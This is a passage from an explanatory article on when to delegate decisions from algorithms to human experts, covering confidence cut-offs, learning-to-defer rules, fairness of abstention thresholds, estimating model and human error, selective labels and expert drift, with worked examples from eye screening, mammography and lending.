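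The absence of mistakes in the first 44% of photographs is the strongest finding in the experiment. If the triage score were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes, each mistake would have had a 56% chance of falling outside that group. The chance that about 73 independent mistakes would all fall outside it is less than one in a billion billion. Mistakes on a patient's two eyes may not be independent, but even for 36 independent mistakes the chance is only about one in a billion. The algorithm's errors were therefore concentrated in a part of the set that could be identified using the score. This supports automating the easy photographs, but it doesn't establish that doctors do better on the difficult ones. The evidence for that is the much smaller gain from triage.

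On the second set, the error-free groups were smaller and less stable. The algorithm's error rate was about 10%, partly because the ground truth was noisier. In one of the three repetitions, two photographs that the algorithm misjudged appeared only 10% of the way through the error predictors' ranking, which lowered the error-free share from 24% to 10%. Raghu and colleagues note that without those two errors, the predictors do about as well as m(1 − m). But a clinic that automates photographs because it expects no errors on them could not ignore those two errors.

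As with the 400 easy scans in the invented clinic, the true error rate here may still be above zero. If the algorithm errs with probability p on each photograph, the chance of seeing no errors on n independent photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication treat 3/n as the probable upper limit of its risk. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can say only that the risk is probably below 1%.

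In the eye experiment, n is the number of photographs in the error-free group. If the whole set had 1,813 photographs, an error-free group of 44% has about 798, and the upper limit is 3/798, or 0.38%. For the 35% identified by m(1 − m), n is about 635 and the limit is 0.47%. The three repetitions do not triple n, because they used the same photographs.

The limit could be lower if Raghu and colleagues used a larger set. Krause and colleagues had another adjudicated set of 3,547 gradable photographs, and 44% of those would give a limit of 0.19%. But the limit could be higher, because the 1,813 photographs came from only about 1,000 people. If the algorithm was always either right on both of a person's eyes or wrong on both, n would be closer to 440 and the limit about 0.7%. These limits apply to the average risk across the whole group, and the risk presumably rises towards the end of the ranking,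 where the first errors appear.

A screening programme that takes 100,000 similar photographs a year would automate 44,000 of them. At an error rate of 0.38%, about 165 of those would be wrong each year, although the true number could be far lower. Most of the errors would probably be misses. In the adjudicated set, 88% of the photographs were non-referable, so the algorithm's most confident answers are likely to be mostly "no".

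If doctors err on 1% of the same photographs, the limit of 0.38% justifies automation as long as λ, the extra weight on the algorithm's errors, is no more than about 2.7.

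## When is an uncertainty threshold enough to trigger delegation?

The triage score requires an estimate of human error on every case, which an organisation can only learn from many past human decisions. A simpler system uses only the algorithm's confidence and delegates every case below a fixed cut-off. In the eye experiment, a crude uncertainty measure of this kind achieved part of the gain from triage without any information about the doctors. A confidence cut-off does as well as the triage score on some tasks, but on others it does worse than letting the algorithm decide every case.

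### Chow's rule

The cut-off goes back to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957 and to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Chow's rule gives delegation a fixed cost c, measured in errors, so with c = 0.1 delegating ten cases is as bad as making one mistake. Let p be the algorithm's confidence in its answer, and assume that it is calibrated. The two options then cost:

> Let the algorithm decide: 1 − p
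> Delegate: c

Delegating has the lower expected loss when 1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the system delegates every case on which the algorithm is less than 90% confident. On a yes-or-no question, confidence never falls below 50%, so if c is 0.5 or more, the system delegates nothing.

The 1970 paper also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected. Suppose an operator lowers the cut-off from 90% to 89%. The algorithm then decides additional cases, each with a 10% to 11% chance of error, so every 100 of them add 10 to 11 errors. Adding up the errors from each such step, starting from a cut-off that rejects every case, gives the total number of errors without checking any answers.

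That calculation and the rule both fail if the confidence is wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* tested the rule on remote-sensing images and found that a single cut-off no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Using a separate cut-off for each answer did better. For example, a program needs a higher cut-off for "healthy" than for "ill" if it is right on only 80% of the cases it calls "healthy" with 90% confidence, but its confidence in "ill" matches its accuracy.

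### Fixing the share of cases

Many organisations know how many cases their staff can review, but not how many errors a review would have to prevent to be worthwhile. Selective classification suits them better because the operator chooses the share of cases the algorithm decides, called its coverage, and sets the uncertainty threshold to match. The usual way to judge such a system is to plot accuracy against coverage, measuring accuracy only on the cases the algorithm decides.

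Fixing the share of cases to delegate leads to the same family of rules as fixing the cost of delegating. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, under mild conditions, every delegation rate corresponds to some cost c. In the invented clinic with 1,000 scans, the algorithm errs on 25% of the odd scans and 5% of the middling ones. The rule therefore delegates only the odd scans for any c between 0.05 and 0.25, which gives a coverage of 95%.

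The accuracy curve leaves out what happens to the delegated cases. Here are the results for the same clinic, with one reading for each delegated scan:

| Scans delegated | Coverage | Accuracy on the scans kept | Errors by the whole clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.0% | 40 |
| Odd | 95% | 97.1% | 32.5 |
| Odd and middling | 40% | 100% | 49 |

A manager who looked only at accuracy on the scans the algorithm kept would choose the last row, which has the most errors overall. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead plot the whole system's errors against the share of cases delegated, which is more useful when somebody has to decide the delegated cases.

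### When the human can err too

Chow's rule does not account for how a human's accuracy varies from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag proved that when all errors are equally bad and using human time carries no penalty, the best rule is to delegate whenever the human is at least as likely as the algorithm to be right about the case. If consulting the human does carry a penalty, the rule adds it to the human's chance of error.

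Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, added a limit b on the share of cases that humans can take. For any fixed algorithm, they proved that the best policy is:

> Delegate x if (algorithm's expected loss on x) − (human's expected loss on x) > t.

The left side is the negative of the triage score, and the proof uses the same rearrangement as sorting by triage score. The planner delegates the cases with the largest differences first and stops when the budget runs out or the differences are no longer positive.

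The threshold t is the difference at which the planner stops. Okati and colleagues define it as the value of τ, zero or larger, that minimises

> τb + average of max(difference − τ, 0).

As τ rises, this expression changes at a rate of b minus the share of cases whose difference exceeds τ, so it is lowest where that share equals b. If the human would do better on a share of cases smaller than b, t is zero and part of the budget goes unused. Otherwise, t is the expected number of errors that one more reading would prevent. If t is 0.03, 100 more readings would prevent about three errors.

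The theorem needs a small amendment when many cases have the same score. If the clinic can delegate only 30 of its 50 unusual scans, a rule that treats identical scans identically must delegate all of them or none. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, proved that finding the best all-or-none rule under such a limit is NP-hard in general, because it amounts to packing groups of different sizes into a limited space. Allowing the system to pick 30 of the 50 at random removes the difficulty.

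The two rules can make opposite decisions about the same cases. On case 1, the algorithm is right with probability 0.60 and the human with probability 0.55. On case 2, the algorithm is right with probability 0.90 and the human with probability 0.98. A confidence cut-off of 0.75 delegates only case 1, whereas the difference rule with t = 0 delegates only case 2.

| Policy | Expected errors, case 1 | Expected errors, case 2 | Total |
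|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides both | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Human decides both | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Confidence cut-off of 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Difference rule | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The cut-off is the worst of the four policies. Any cut-off high enough to delegate case 2 also delegates case 1, so no cut-off can do better than 0.47.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from using the wrong rule is the sum of the differences on the cases it assigns wrongly. Here, delegating case 1 adds 0.05 and keeping case 2 adds 0.08, for a total gap of 0.13 between the two rules. Mistakes about cases near the threshold therefore add little to the loss, and a rough estimate of human error may be good enough.

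### When the two rules agree

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the two rules give the same trade-off curve if they rank the cases in the same order. The simplest example is a human who is equally likely to err on every case. If doctors err on 5% of scans of every kind and t is 0.02, the difference rule delegates whenever the algorithm's chance of erring exceeds 7%. This is Chow's rule with c = 0.07, so here c is the human error rate plus the value of the human's time.

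Human error can vary without changing how cases rank by their benefit from delegation. If it rises by half a percentage point for every point by which the algorithm's error rises, a human still helps most on the cases where the algorithm is least confident. The ranking changes when human error rises faster than the algorithm's or is largely unrelated to it.

In practice, the two rankings don't have to agree fully, as long as they put the same cases on the delegated side of the cut-off. In the invented clinic, the triage scores and the algorithm's confidence rank the easy and middling scans differently, but both put the odd scans first for delegation. A confidence cut-off of 90% therefore picks out the right 50 scans.

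Jitkrittum and colleagues tested when a confidence cut-off fails, using a larger image-recognition model in place of the human. In one experiment, they trained the larger model on every dog picture in a standard collection and a varying fraction of the other pictures. When they included all the other pictures, delegation rules that accounted for the larger model's strengths did little better than a plain confidence cut-off. When they included only 4% or 2% of them, the cut-off did clearly worse than those rules, because it kept delegating pictures of other things to a model that now specialized in dogs.

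They found two more situations in which a confidence cut-off falls short. In the first, they gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 image classes, and the cut-off wasted its limited delegations on images that neither model could classify. In the second, the mix of classes changed between training and testing. Both models learned from 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then were tested on all classes equally often. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence did not reflect this.

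Human experts are probably more like the dog specialist than like a reader with a constant error rate. A moderator who speaks Portuguese is far more useful on Portuguese posts than on posts in other languages, however confident the algorithm is about those other posts. But the experiments used pairs of models trained on related data, so they don't measure how often a cut-off fails with people.

The more elaborate rule can also fail. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict where the larger model would do better, but it sometimes overfitted its training pictures and did badly on new ones. This happened when the larger model had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, which made its strengths harder to predict. If a system can detect no pattern in human errors, the best available estimate is the same human error rate for every case, and the difference rule becomes a confidence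 cut-off.

### When misses cost more than false alarms

Confidence can be a misleading guide to delegation even when the human is equally reliable on every case, if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose the loss is 20 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for delegating a case. If q is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected loss is 20q for answering "healthy" and 1 − q for answering "ill". The algorithm should answer "healthy" when q is below 1.5%, answer "ill" when q is above 70%, and delegate everything in between. It should therefore delegate at 98% confidence that a patient is healthy, but not at 75% confidence that a patient is ill.

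Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, worked out cut-offs of this kind for breast cancer screening in the United States. Their model compares three strategies by cost:

- Under the expert-alone strategy, a radiologist reads every mammogram.
- Under delegation, the AI gives each mammogram a risk score and clears those below a cut-off, and a radiologist reads the others. The AI never recalls a woman for further tests by itself.
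- Under automation, the AI clears every woman below a cut-off and recalls every woman above it.

A reading costs $167 in the model, and a follow-up examination costs at least $1,224. A missed cancer costs at least $756,156, the average payment to settle a claim, adjusted for inflation. The radiologists find 85.6% of cancers and wrongly recall 9.5% of healthy women.

An earlier version of the model, by Ahsen, Ayvaci and Mookerjee, in *When Machines Will Take Over?*, contains a formula for the best cut-off. It can be restated in terms of q, the probability that a woman has cancer. The hospital should delegate when

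> q / (1 − q) > (reading cost + 0.095 × follow-up cost) / (0.856 × (cost of a miss − follow-up cost) − reading cost).

With the lowest cost figures, the right side is $283 divided by about $646,000, so the hospital should send a mammogram to a radiologist whenever the chance of cancer exceeds about 0.044%, or one in 2,300. The population average is 0.127%, so the AI should clear only women whose risk is about a third of the average or less, whereas a rule that required 99% confidence would clear nearly everyone.

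The result depends heavily on the cost assigned to a missed cancer. The model includes a full settlement for every missed cancer, although many presumably never lead to one. If only one in ten did, the cut-off would rise to about 0.45%, more than three times the average risk, and the AI would clear most women. A hospital that counted only its legal bills would then let the AI decide far more of the cases in which cancer is present. The model accounts for harm to the patient only through those bills.

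A single cut-off on the risk score is enough in *When Machines Will Take Over?* because the paper assumes that, once we know whether a woman has cancer, her AI score gives no further information about what a radiologist would say. A radiologist is then as likely to find a cancer with a low score as one with a high score. If faint tumours are hard for both the AI and radiologists to detect, sending low-scoring mammograms to a radiologist achieves less than the model implies, and the cut-off should be higher.

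Ahsen and colleagues find that, where radiologists are accurate enough to be worth their cost, the cheapest strategy usually changes from experts alone to delegation and then to automation as AI improves. For some combinations of cost and accuracy, delegation is never cheapest, and the hospital should switch directly from experts alone to automation. If an AI's misses carry greater legal liability than a radiologist's, the choice can move back towards experts alone. The weight λ in Raghu and colleagues' objective has a similar effect.

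They also tested the strategies on 25,657 mammograms, using 18 algorithms from a public contest, none of which beat radiologists. With low prices for the algorithm and for litigation, delegation with the best algorithm still cost only $343.69 per mammogram, compared with $497.92 for radiologists alone, a saving of about 31%. At those prices, delegation was the cheapest strategy for most of the 18 algorithms. With high prices, the saving was 17.5%, and delegation saved money only with the four best algorithms.

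Those estimated savings are probably somewhat too high, because Ahsen and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same samples they used to measure the costs. The hospital saves through fewer readings and false alarms, and accepts some additional missed cancers in return. Because the AI can only remove mammograms from the radiologists' pile, this form of delegation cannot catch a cancer the radiologists would have missed.

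### How one threshold treats different groups

A cut-off that lowers the average error rate can fail to lower it for some groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence cut-offs on five image and text datasets. In each, models tend to learn a shortcut that works for most cases but fails for a particular group. For example, one dataset is used to train models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. Detection matters most for these patients because they may still be undiagnosed.

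As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy on the cases they answered rose in all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the model identifies hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.

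A confidence cut-off removes low-confidence answers, so it helps a group only if the group's errors are concentrated among those answers. A model that relies on a shortcut is often confident and wrong when the shortcut fails. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, a stricter cut-off steadily raises a group's accuracy if the model was right on more than half of the group before any cut-off was applied, and steadily lowers it if the model was right on less than half. The CelebA results fit this, since the model's accuracy on the worst group started below 50%.

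They also compared each cut-off with a hypothetical system that kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them at random, ignoring group. The worst-performing groups did better under this system. Using the models' confidence to decide when to abstain therefore shifted the benefit of abstaining towards groups that were already doing well.

These figures cover only the cases that the algorithm keeps, and Jones and colleagues left the delegated cases to later work. The accuracy people experience also depends on the humans who decide those cases. Suppose a system delegated half of each of the two MultiNLI groups to people who are right 95% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 85% in the worst group and 95% in the other, a gap of 10 points instead of the original 12. The gap on the automated half, which nobody would be checking, would still be 20 points.

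A cut-off does not always widen gaps between groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstaining clearly reduced errors, but its effect on two standard measures of fairness between groups was unreliable, much like that of abstaining at random. The danger seems greatest where a model has learned a shortcut, the situation Jones and colleagues chose to study.

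Delegating a case to a human can itself disadvantage the person it concerns. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider credit applicants who have thin records because lenders have rarely served people like them. A model is less certain about these applicants, so a uniform cut-off sends more of them to manual review, which takes longer and varies with the loan officer. They argue that such a threshold, though it looks neutral, risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. In the systems they analyse, a human makes every decision, and the question is whether to withhold the model's uncertain predictions from that person. They prefer to show the predictions with a warning, mainly on legal grounds, but say it is uncertain whether the warning improves decisions.

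Researchers have proposed several remedies for unequal thresholds, which intervene at different points:

- **Training.** Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. Stricter cut-offs then consistently improved accuracy in the worst groups, although small gaps remained in two of the five collections. The method needs to know people's groups during training. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a related result for predicting quantities. If the model's internal summary of a case captures everything that group membership could reveal about the outcome, abstaining on uncertain cases reduces error in every group.
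- **Separate cut-offs.** Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, fix the share of each group that the algorithm decides and equalise the rate of "yes" answers among those cases. Their method works on top of an existing model and needs no new labelled data, but it must know each person's group when making a decision.
- **Other reasons to abstain.** *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that also rejects predictions at high risk of being unfair. In its tests, miss rates fell for women and Black people, and error rates became more equal. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that most methods check only a few broad groups and that confidence cut-offs penalise small subgroups. Its own method fills in thin evidence about a small subgroup from the broader groups that contain it,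 and abstains only when the data rule out every consistent answer.

Most of these methods control what the algorithm does and do not account for the human. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes people will treat the delegated cases accurately and fairly. Charusaie and Samadi point out that even a fair algorithm and a fair human can form an unfair system.

For example, suppose an algorithm and a loan officer each approve 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. Half the applications in each group are simple and half are complex. In group A, the algorithm approves 40 of the simple applications and 10 of the complex ones, while the officer approves 10 simple and 40 complex. In group B, the algorithm and the officer do the reverse. If the bank automates the simple applications and delegates the complex ones, it approves 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. Charusaie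 and Samadi therefore choose the algorithm's answers and the delegation rule together, and limit the gap between groups in the final decisions.

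## How can a system tell who will err on the case at hand?

To compare the algorithm with the human on a case, a planner must estimate how likely each is to err. Several methods estimate the algorithm's chance of error, but they tend to fail when the algorithm is confidently wrong, and a delegation system leaves those mistakes unchecked. The human's chance of error is harder to estimate because most records hold only one or two human answers per case, and some hold no correct answer to score them against.

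### Confidence and recalibration

The easiest way to estimate the algorithm's error is to use the confidence it already reports, but this is often poorly calibrated. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked an untrained language model, the type of program behind chatbots, whether another model, Gemma3-27B, had answered questions correctly on a large multiple-choice exam called MMLU. The probabilities it gave were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

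Recalibration adjusts a system's stated confidence to match its past accuracy. If answers given with 95% confidence were right 80% of the time, the system reports 80% instead. Xiao and colleagues recalibrated using 5% of their graded answers, roughly 700 per model.

Recalibration usually doesn't change the order in which cases are ranked by risk, because it moves all answers with the same confidence together. A common measure of that ranking is the AUC, the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. When Xiao and colleagues recalibrated one of their predictors, its average miscalibration on Gemma's answers fell from 2.9 to 1.6 points, but its AUC stayed at 86.5%. An organisation that delegates the least certain 10% of cases would therefore delegate the same cases as before. Recalibration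 helps a planner compare the algorithm's error with a cost or with a human's error, but it doesn't help to find a wrong answer among a thousand right ones with the same confidence.

### A second model that predicts mistakes

To improve the order, engineers can train a separate model on a record of the algorithm's right and wrong answers, as Raghu and colleagues did for eye scans. Xiao and colleagues trained one such predictor on graded answers from eight language models. On Gemma's answers, its AUC was 86.5%, compared with 70.7% for the untrained model's judgments. At an accepted error rate of 5%, it allowed 30% more coverage than the confidence of Llama3-70B, a much larger model.

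Xiao and colleagues found little sign that a model is better than other models at predicting its own mistakes. Given only the question, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were about equally good at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly, and also about equally good at predicting whether Qwen would. When they also had the answer, Qwen was better at both predictions, probably because it knew more of the right answers. So a good record of a model's past mistakes may be more useful than access to the model itself.

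A record of past mistakes is less useful for new kinds of cases. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. The probe used the model's internal activity after it had read the question and before it began to answer. A probe trained on trivia also predicted success on other collections of factual questions. But according to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained in one domain, such as factual questions, don't consistently work in another, such as mathematics.

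*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports a similar test on programming. Two language models judged whether pieces of code were correct, and several predictors estimated whether each judgment could be trusted. None of these predictors transferred reliably between algorithmic puzzles and practical tasks. Predictors of whether the code itself was correct transferred better, largely by recognising problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less able to tell good solutions from bad ones for the same problem.

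A little new data can repair some of the loss. On a new dataset, Xiao and colleagues' predictor ranked answers better than one trained on that dataset, and recalibrating it with 5% of the new data made it as well calibrated as the other. An organisation could therefore grade a small sample and recalibrate its predictor whenever its cases change, provided that someone notices the change.

### Asking the same question again

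An operator can also ask a language model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This works if the model's mistakes vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that changed from those that the model repeated every time. They then tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. An answer that never varies gets the lowest possible uncertainty, whether it is right or wrong. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, the method's AUC was 88% on the errors that varied and 46% on those that did not. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUC on repeated errors ranged from 36% to 54%, which is about as good as guessing, or worse.

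Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but they repeated the same error across samples about as often as smaller models did, or slightly more often. Repeated sampling could therefore detect a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, keeping everything else about each model fixed. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. The rate rose for both model sizes on all five sets of problems. Reasoning also made the models much more accurate, reducing the share of problems they got wrong more often than right from 37% to 14%.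 But the remaining errors were harder to detect by looking for disagreement among a model's answers.

Althoubi also found that a confidence signal can reverse. When the smaller model gave its final answer a high probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. If an operator tuned a cut-off with reasoning off and then switched it on, the system could start delegating the wrong cases.

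Asking a different model seems more promising. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the first model's internal activity with a probe on a second model's. This raised the AUC for detecting Llama3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions from 79% to 87%. Many confident mistakes still go undetected, and the gain would presumably be smaller for two models trained on the same misconceptions.

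### Why human error is harder to estimate

Engineers can rerun an algorithm on thousands of old cases at little cost, but they have to pay a doctor for every extra reading. In the eye experiment, most training photographs had only one to three grades, which is far too few to estimate human error on a single photograph. If each doctor has a 25% chance of misgrading a photograph, three doctors will all grade it correctly 42% of the time.

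A system therefore has to pool evidence across cases. From many photographs with a few grades each, it can learn which visible features tend to accompany human mistakes. But identifying a mistake requires ground truth, which is also scarce. Raghu and colleagues instead used disagreement between doctors, which they could measure wherever a photograph had at least two grades.

### Direct Uncertainty Prediction

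In their work on medical second opinions, Raghu and colleagues compared two ways to predict disagreement from a photograph. Both start from a score for how much the doctors disagreed. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of doctors who gave each of the five grades, the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ is:

> disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

If three quarters of doctors choose grade 2 and the rest choose grade 3, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375. Raghu and colleagues also used the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences, such as the one between grades 1 and 4.

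The indirect method trains a classifier to predict the five shares and then puts its predictions into the formula. Direct Uncertainty Prediction instead trains a network to predict whether disagreement is high or low.

The two methods can give different answers when doctors know something that the photograph does not show. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have photographs that look the same. From the medical history, every doctor gives the first group grade 1 and the second group grade 3, so the true disagreement score is 0 for every patient. The classifier cannot tell the groups apart, so it correctly predicts a 50% share for each of the two grades. From these shares, the formula gives a disagreement of 0.5. A network trained directly on disagreement predicts 0, because doctors never disagree about patients with such photographs.

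Raghu and colleagues proved a general version of this. The direct method estimates the average disagreement score among patients whose photographs look alike, which is the best possible prediction from the photograph. The indirect method first averages the grade distributions and then computes the score. The score is concave, so mixing two distributions gives a score at least as high as the average of their separate scores, and the indirect method therefore overstates disagreement. The excess is the variance, among patients with the same photograph, of the share of doctors choosing each grade, summed over the five grades. In the example, this is 0.25 for grade 1 plus 0.25 for grade 3, or 0.5.

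If the excess were the same for every photograph, it would not affect the ranking, and triage could ignore it. Raghu and colleagues give a toy example in which the excess leaves the indirect method unable to rank cases. Each case is a number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and +1, and labellers have to say which curve it came from. They disagree mostly about numbers near zero. The model receives the number without its sign. A classifier can then only assign each curve a probability of one half, so the indirect method gives every case the same score, while the direct method can recover the true disagreement.

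The direct method also did better on real photographs. The table compares the best version of each method by AUC. The best version of the indirect method usually included recalibration and extra training on photographs with several grades.

| What the score had to predict | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement between doctors | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| High variance of grades | 70.6% | 74.8% |
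| Doctors' majority grade differs from the adjudicated grade | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Doctors' referral decision differs from the adjudicated one | 85.5% | 86.2% |

The direct method did better than the indirect method in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on the referral decision, which matters most for triage. For ranking photographs by their need for a second opinion, the indirect method was as good as having about four doctors' grades per photograph, and the direct method was as good as having five.

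Hidden information may not explain all of this gain. In the automation paper, Raghu and colleagues say that the doctors graded each photograph independently, and they mention no medical records. The direct method also did better by 12.2 and 6.2 points in two tests on artificially blurred pictures, where the theorem's condition did not hold. Perhaps a network trained on disagreement learns features that predict it better.

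### When experts agree and are wrong

Disagreement among doctors is an imperfect substitute for their error rate. If each doctor independently has a chance e of erring on a yes-or-no case, two doctors disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% whether e is 10% or 90%. A system that treats low disagreement as low human error would therefore send doctors cases that they get wrong 90% of the time.

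In the adjudicated eye photographs, three retina specialists working alone found 88.1% of referable disease by majority vote. They identified the other 11.9%, about 25 photographs, only through discussion. Krause and colleagues also examined why the majority of three ophthalmologists differed from the panel. In 36% of these cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and in 20% an image artefact caused the difference. Dust on a lens can look like disease in many photographs, so several doctors may make the same mistake.

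The panel discussed only the photographs on which the specialists had disagreed, so the test missed any errors that all three had made, and the AUC of 86.2% is probably somewhat too high. Disagreement scores work well for choosing patients for a second opinion, but a delegation rule also requires some cases with a more reliable answer, perhaps from a better scan or a later examination.

### When a decision hides the outcome

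In some fields, a human's decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes working with data from a microlender. The records showed repayment outcomes only for applications that a loan officer had approved, because refused applicants had no loan to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects bail, because a judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have reoffended.

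Suppose loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applications, and an algorithm would have approved 100 of those 300. Where the officers and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together. Where the officers approved and the algorithm would have refused, the repayment records show who was right. For the 100 disputed refusals, there are no repayment records. The algorithm makes 100 fewer errors than the officers on these cases if all the applicants would have repaid, and 100 more if all would have defaulted. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow this 200-error range.

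D'Amour explains how a randomised trial of two human decision processes can reduce the uncertainty left by unknown outcomes, because one process may approve people whom the other would refuse. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied such methods to a trial in which judges received a risk score in some cases. Although some outcomes were unknown, they could conclude that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or with a language model made the decisions less accurate.

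Without a trial, researchers need stronger assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. If applications reach officers more or less at random, a lenient officer's approvals show what happens to applicants whom a strict officer would refuse. Researchers can instead assume that the recorded data explain who gets approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results under such assumptions, but only ranges when a judge may have acted on information the algorithm lacked. Such information is also one of the main reasons to delegate, so the assumption is least plausible in the cases where delegation might help most.

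None of this helps with cases that every human refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The records showed whether a child was later placed outside the home only if workers had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed that when the estimated chance of an investigation is below 5%, the algorithm should learn from the workers' "no" as if it were the true outcome.

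This can't be used to decide who should handle the case, though it may be a sensible way to train a predictor. It sets human error to zero on the cases where nobody has checked it, so the triage score there would always favour the human or be tied. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves noted that existing methods for learning to defer do not directly apply here, because neither the human's nor the machine's accuracy is known. In the simulations of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a related method did best except when experts shared a bias, which is its known failure mode.

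A delegation system also creates gaps in its own records, since people answer only the cases it sends them. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show that when delegated cases have a human answer but no machine answer, operators can still compare accuracy on cases just above and just below the cut-off, which should otherwise be similar. The result holds only near the cut-off, but that is where an operator needs it when deciding whether to move the cut-off slightly.

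### Learning a new expert's strengths

Even a good estimate of average human error may be wrong for the person on duty. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) tried to learn each expert's strengths from a few answers. One network condenses an expert's past answers, along with the correct ones, into a numerical profile. Another uses the profile to predict whether that expert would be right about a new picture. The system fills in the answers the expert never gave and trains a delegation rule on the completed record. The rule then needs only 50 answers from a new expert to adapt.

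Ramgolam and colleagues tested this with ten simulated experts on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. With 100 labelled answers per expert, the two main versions of the system were right 88.8% and 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and about 82% for the experts alone. A simpler system that ignored the differences between experts reached 85.8%, so most of the gain came from delegating at all, and about three points came from taking account of those differences.

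These simulated experts were unrealistically easy to learn, because each was always right or always wrong about a class, so one answer per class revealed their whole profile. Real experts differ by degrees. An organisation would need about 140 checked answers in each language to tell a moderator who errs on 5% of Portuguese posts and 15% of Spanish ones from one who is equally good at both. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can do disproportionate harm. When the simulated experts knew only two of the ten classes, the two main versions of delegation did 3.6 and 0.9 points worse than the classifier alone.

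### Tracking an expert who changes

An expert's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system adds a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. For each case, it uses both the image and whether the expert's most recently checked answer was right.

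In the main test, simulated experts classified CIFAR-10 pictures in sessions of 50 steps. Their accuracy rose and fell as it had for three real annotators. The table shows how often the whole system was right.

| Delegation rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate rule for each step of the session | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
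| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
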